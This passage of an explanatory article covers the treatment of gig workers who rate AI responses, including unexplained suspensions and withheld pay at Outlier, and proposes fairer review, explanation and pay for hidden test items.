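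AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* quotes a rater who compared pairs of AI responses for Outlier and earned about $20 to $30. The company then suspended the account for an unspecified policy breach and paid the rater nothing. Outlier replied to AlgorithmWatch but would not answer its specific questions. A contractors' petition, *Stop Outlier AI (Scale AI) from Withholding Earned Wages from Contractors*, alleges that the company has closed hundreds of accounts without warning, explanation or appeal.

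People with deactivated accounts can appeal, at least on paper. According to an undated Outlier form, *Reddit Escalations*, they should email support, wait four days and then submit their ticket number. The form may be newer than the petition, or the petitioners may not have known about it. Either way, a rater who hasn't been told why they were suspended has little to say in the email.

Vendors have reason to be cautious about explaining how they caught someone, because a detailed explanation could help the next person avoid detection. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes online groups in which people try to buy and sell accounts for AI-training work, including Outlier accounts. *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, September 2026) reported that several contractors had lost their jobs for using AI tools. Krista Pawloski, who works on Mechanical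 Turk, told the survey researchers that she understood the vendors' argument but thought withholding explanations punished honest workers, who "deserve to be told why we are losing our livelihood".

### What a fair procedure needs

Raters should know before they start that the queue contains hidden gold items and repeated pairs, roughly how many, and what happens after a low score. This doesn't reveal which items are tests. Liu, Cai and colleagues warned their participants about a hidden check, and those who passed were still more accurate on the other comparisons than those who failed. Disclosure may make raters more careful, which is usually welcome, but the scores will then reflect how they work when they know someone is checking.

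Before a rater loses money for missing gold items, someone who didn't write those items should review them. The reviewer should judge each comparison without seeing the key or the rater's choice, and should also read any reason the rater gave at the time. If a key is wrong or debatable, the organisation should recalculate the affected scores and pay raters any bonus they lost because of it.

The rater should then receive an explanation specific enough to answer, such as "you preferred the longer response in 15 of 18 comparisons with an explicit length limit". Showing the rater five of the missed items and then replacing them would cost about $90, at the earlier estimate of $18 each. That is about a fifth of a week's wages for the median worker in the survey, and a reasonable price for avoiding a wrongful dismissal. Where fraud is likely, the vendor can keep its detection methods private but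 should still state the accusation and have a person, not an automated system, decide the appeal. A dispute about future work also doesn't justify withholding pay for undisputed earlier work.

Test items take as long to judge as any others, so they should earn the same pay. If gold items and repeats each make up 5% of the queue, leaving them unpaid amounts to a 10% pay cut, or about $43 a week for that median worker. Entry tests should be paid too, though 53% of the survey's respondents received no pay for them. A screen of 30 comparisons at five minutes each takes two and a half hours, worth $37.50 at the median wage. Paying for hidden items also helps keep them hidden, since a rater could identify the tests if the pay statement left them out.
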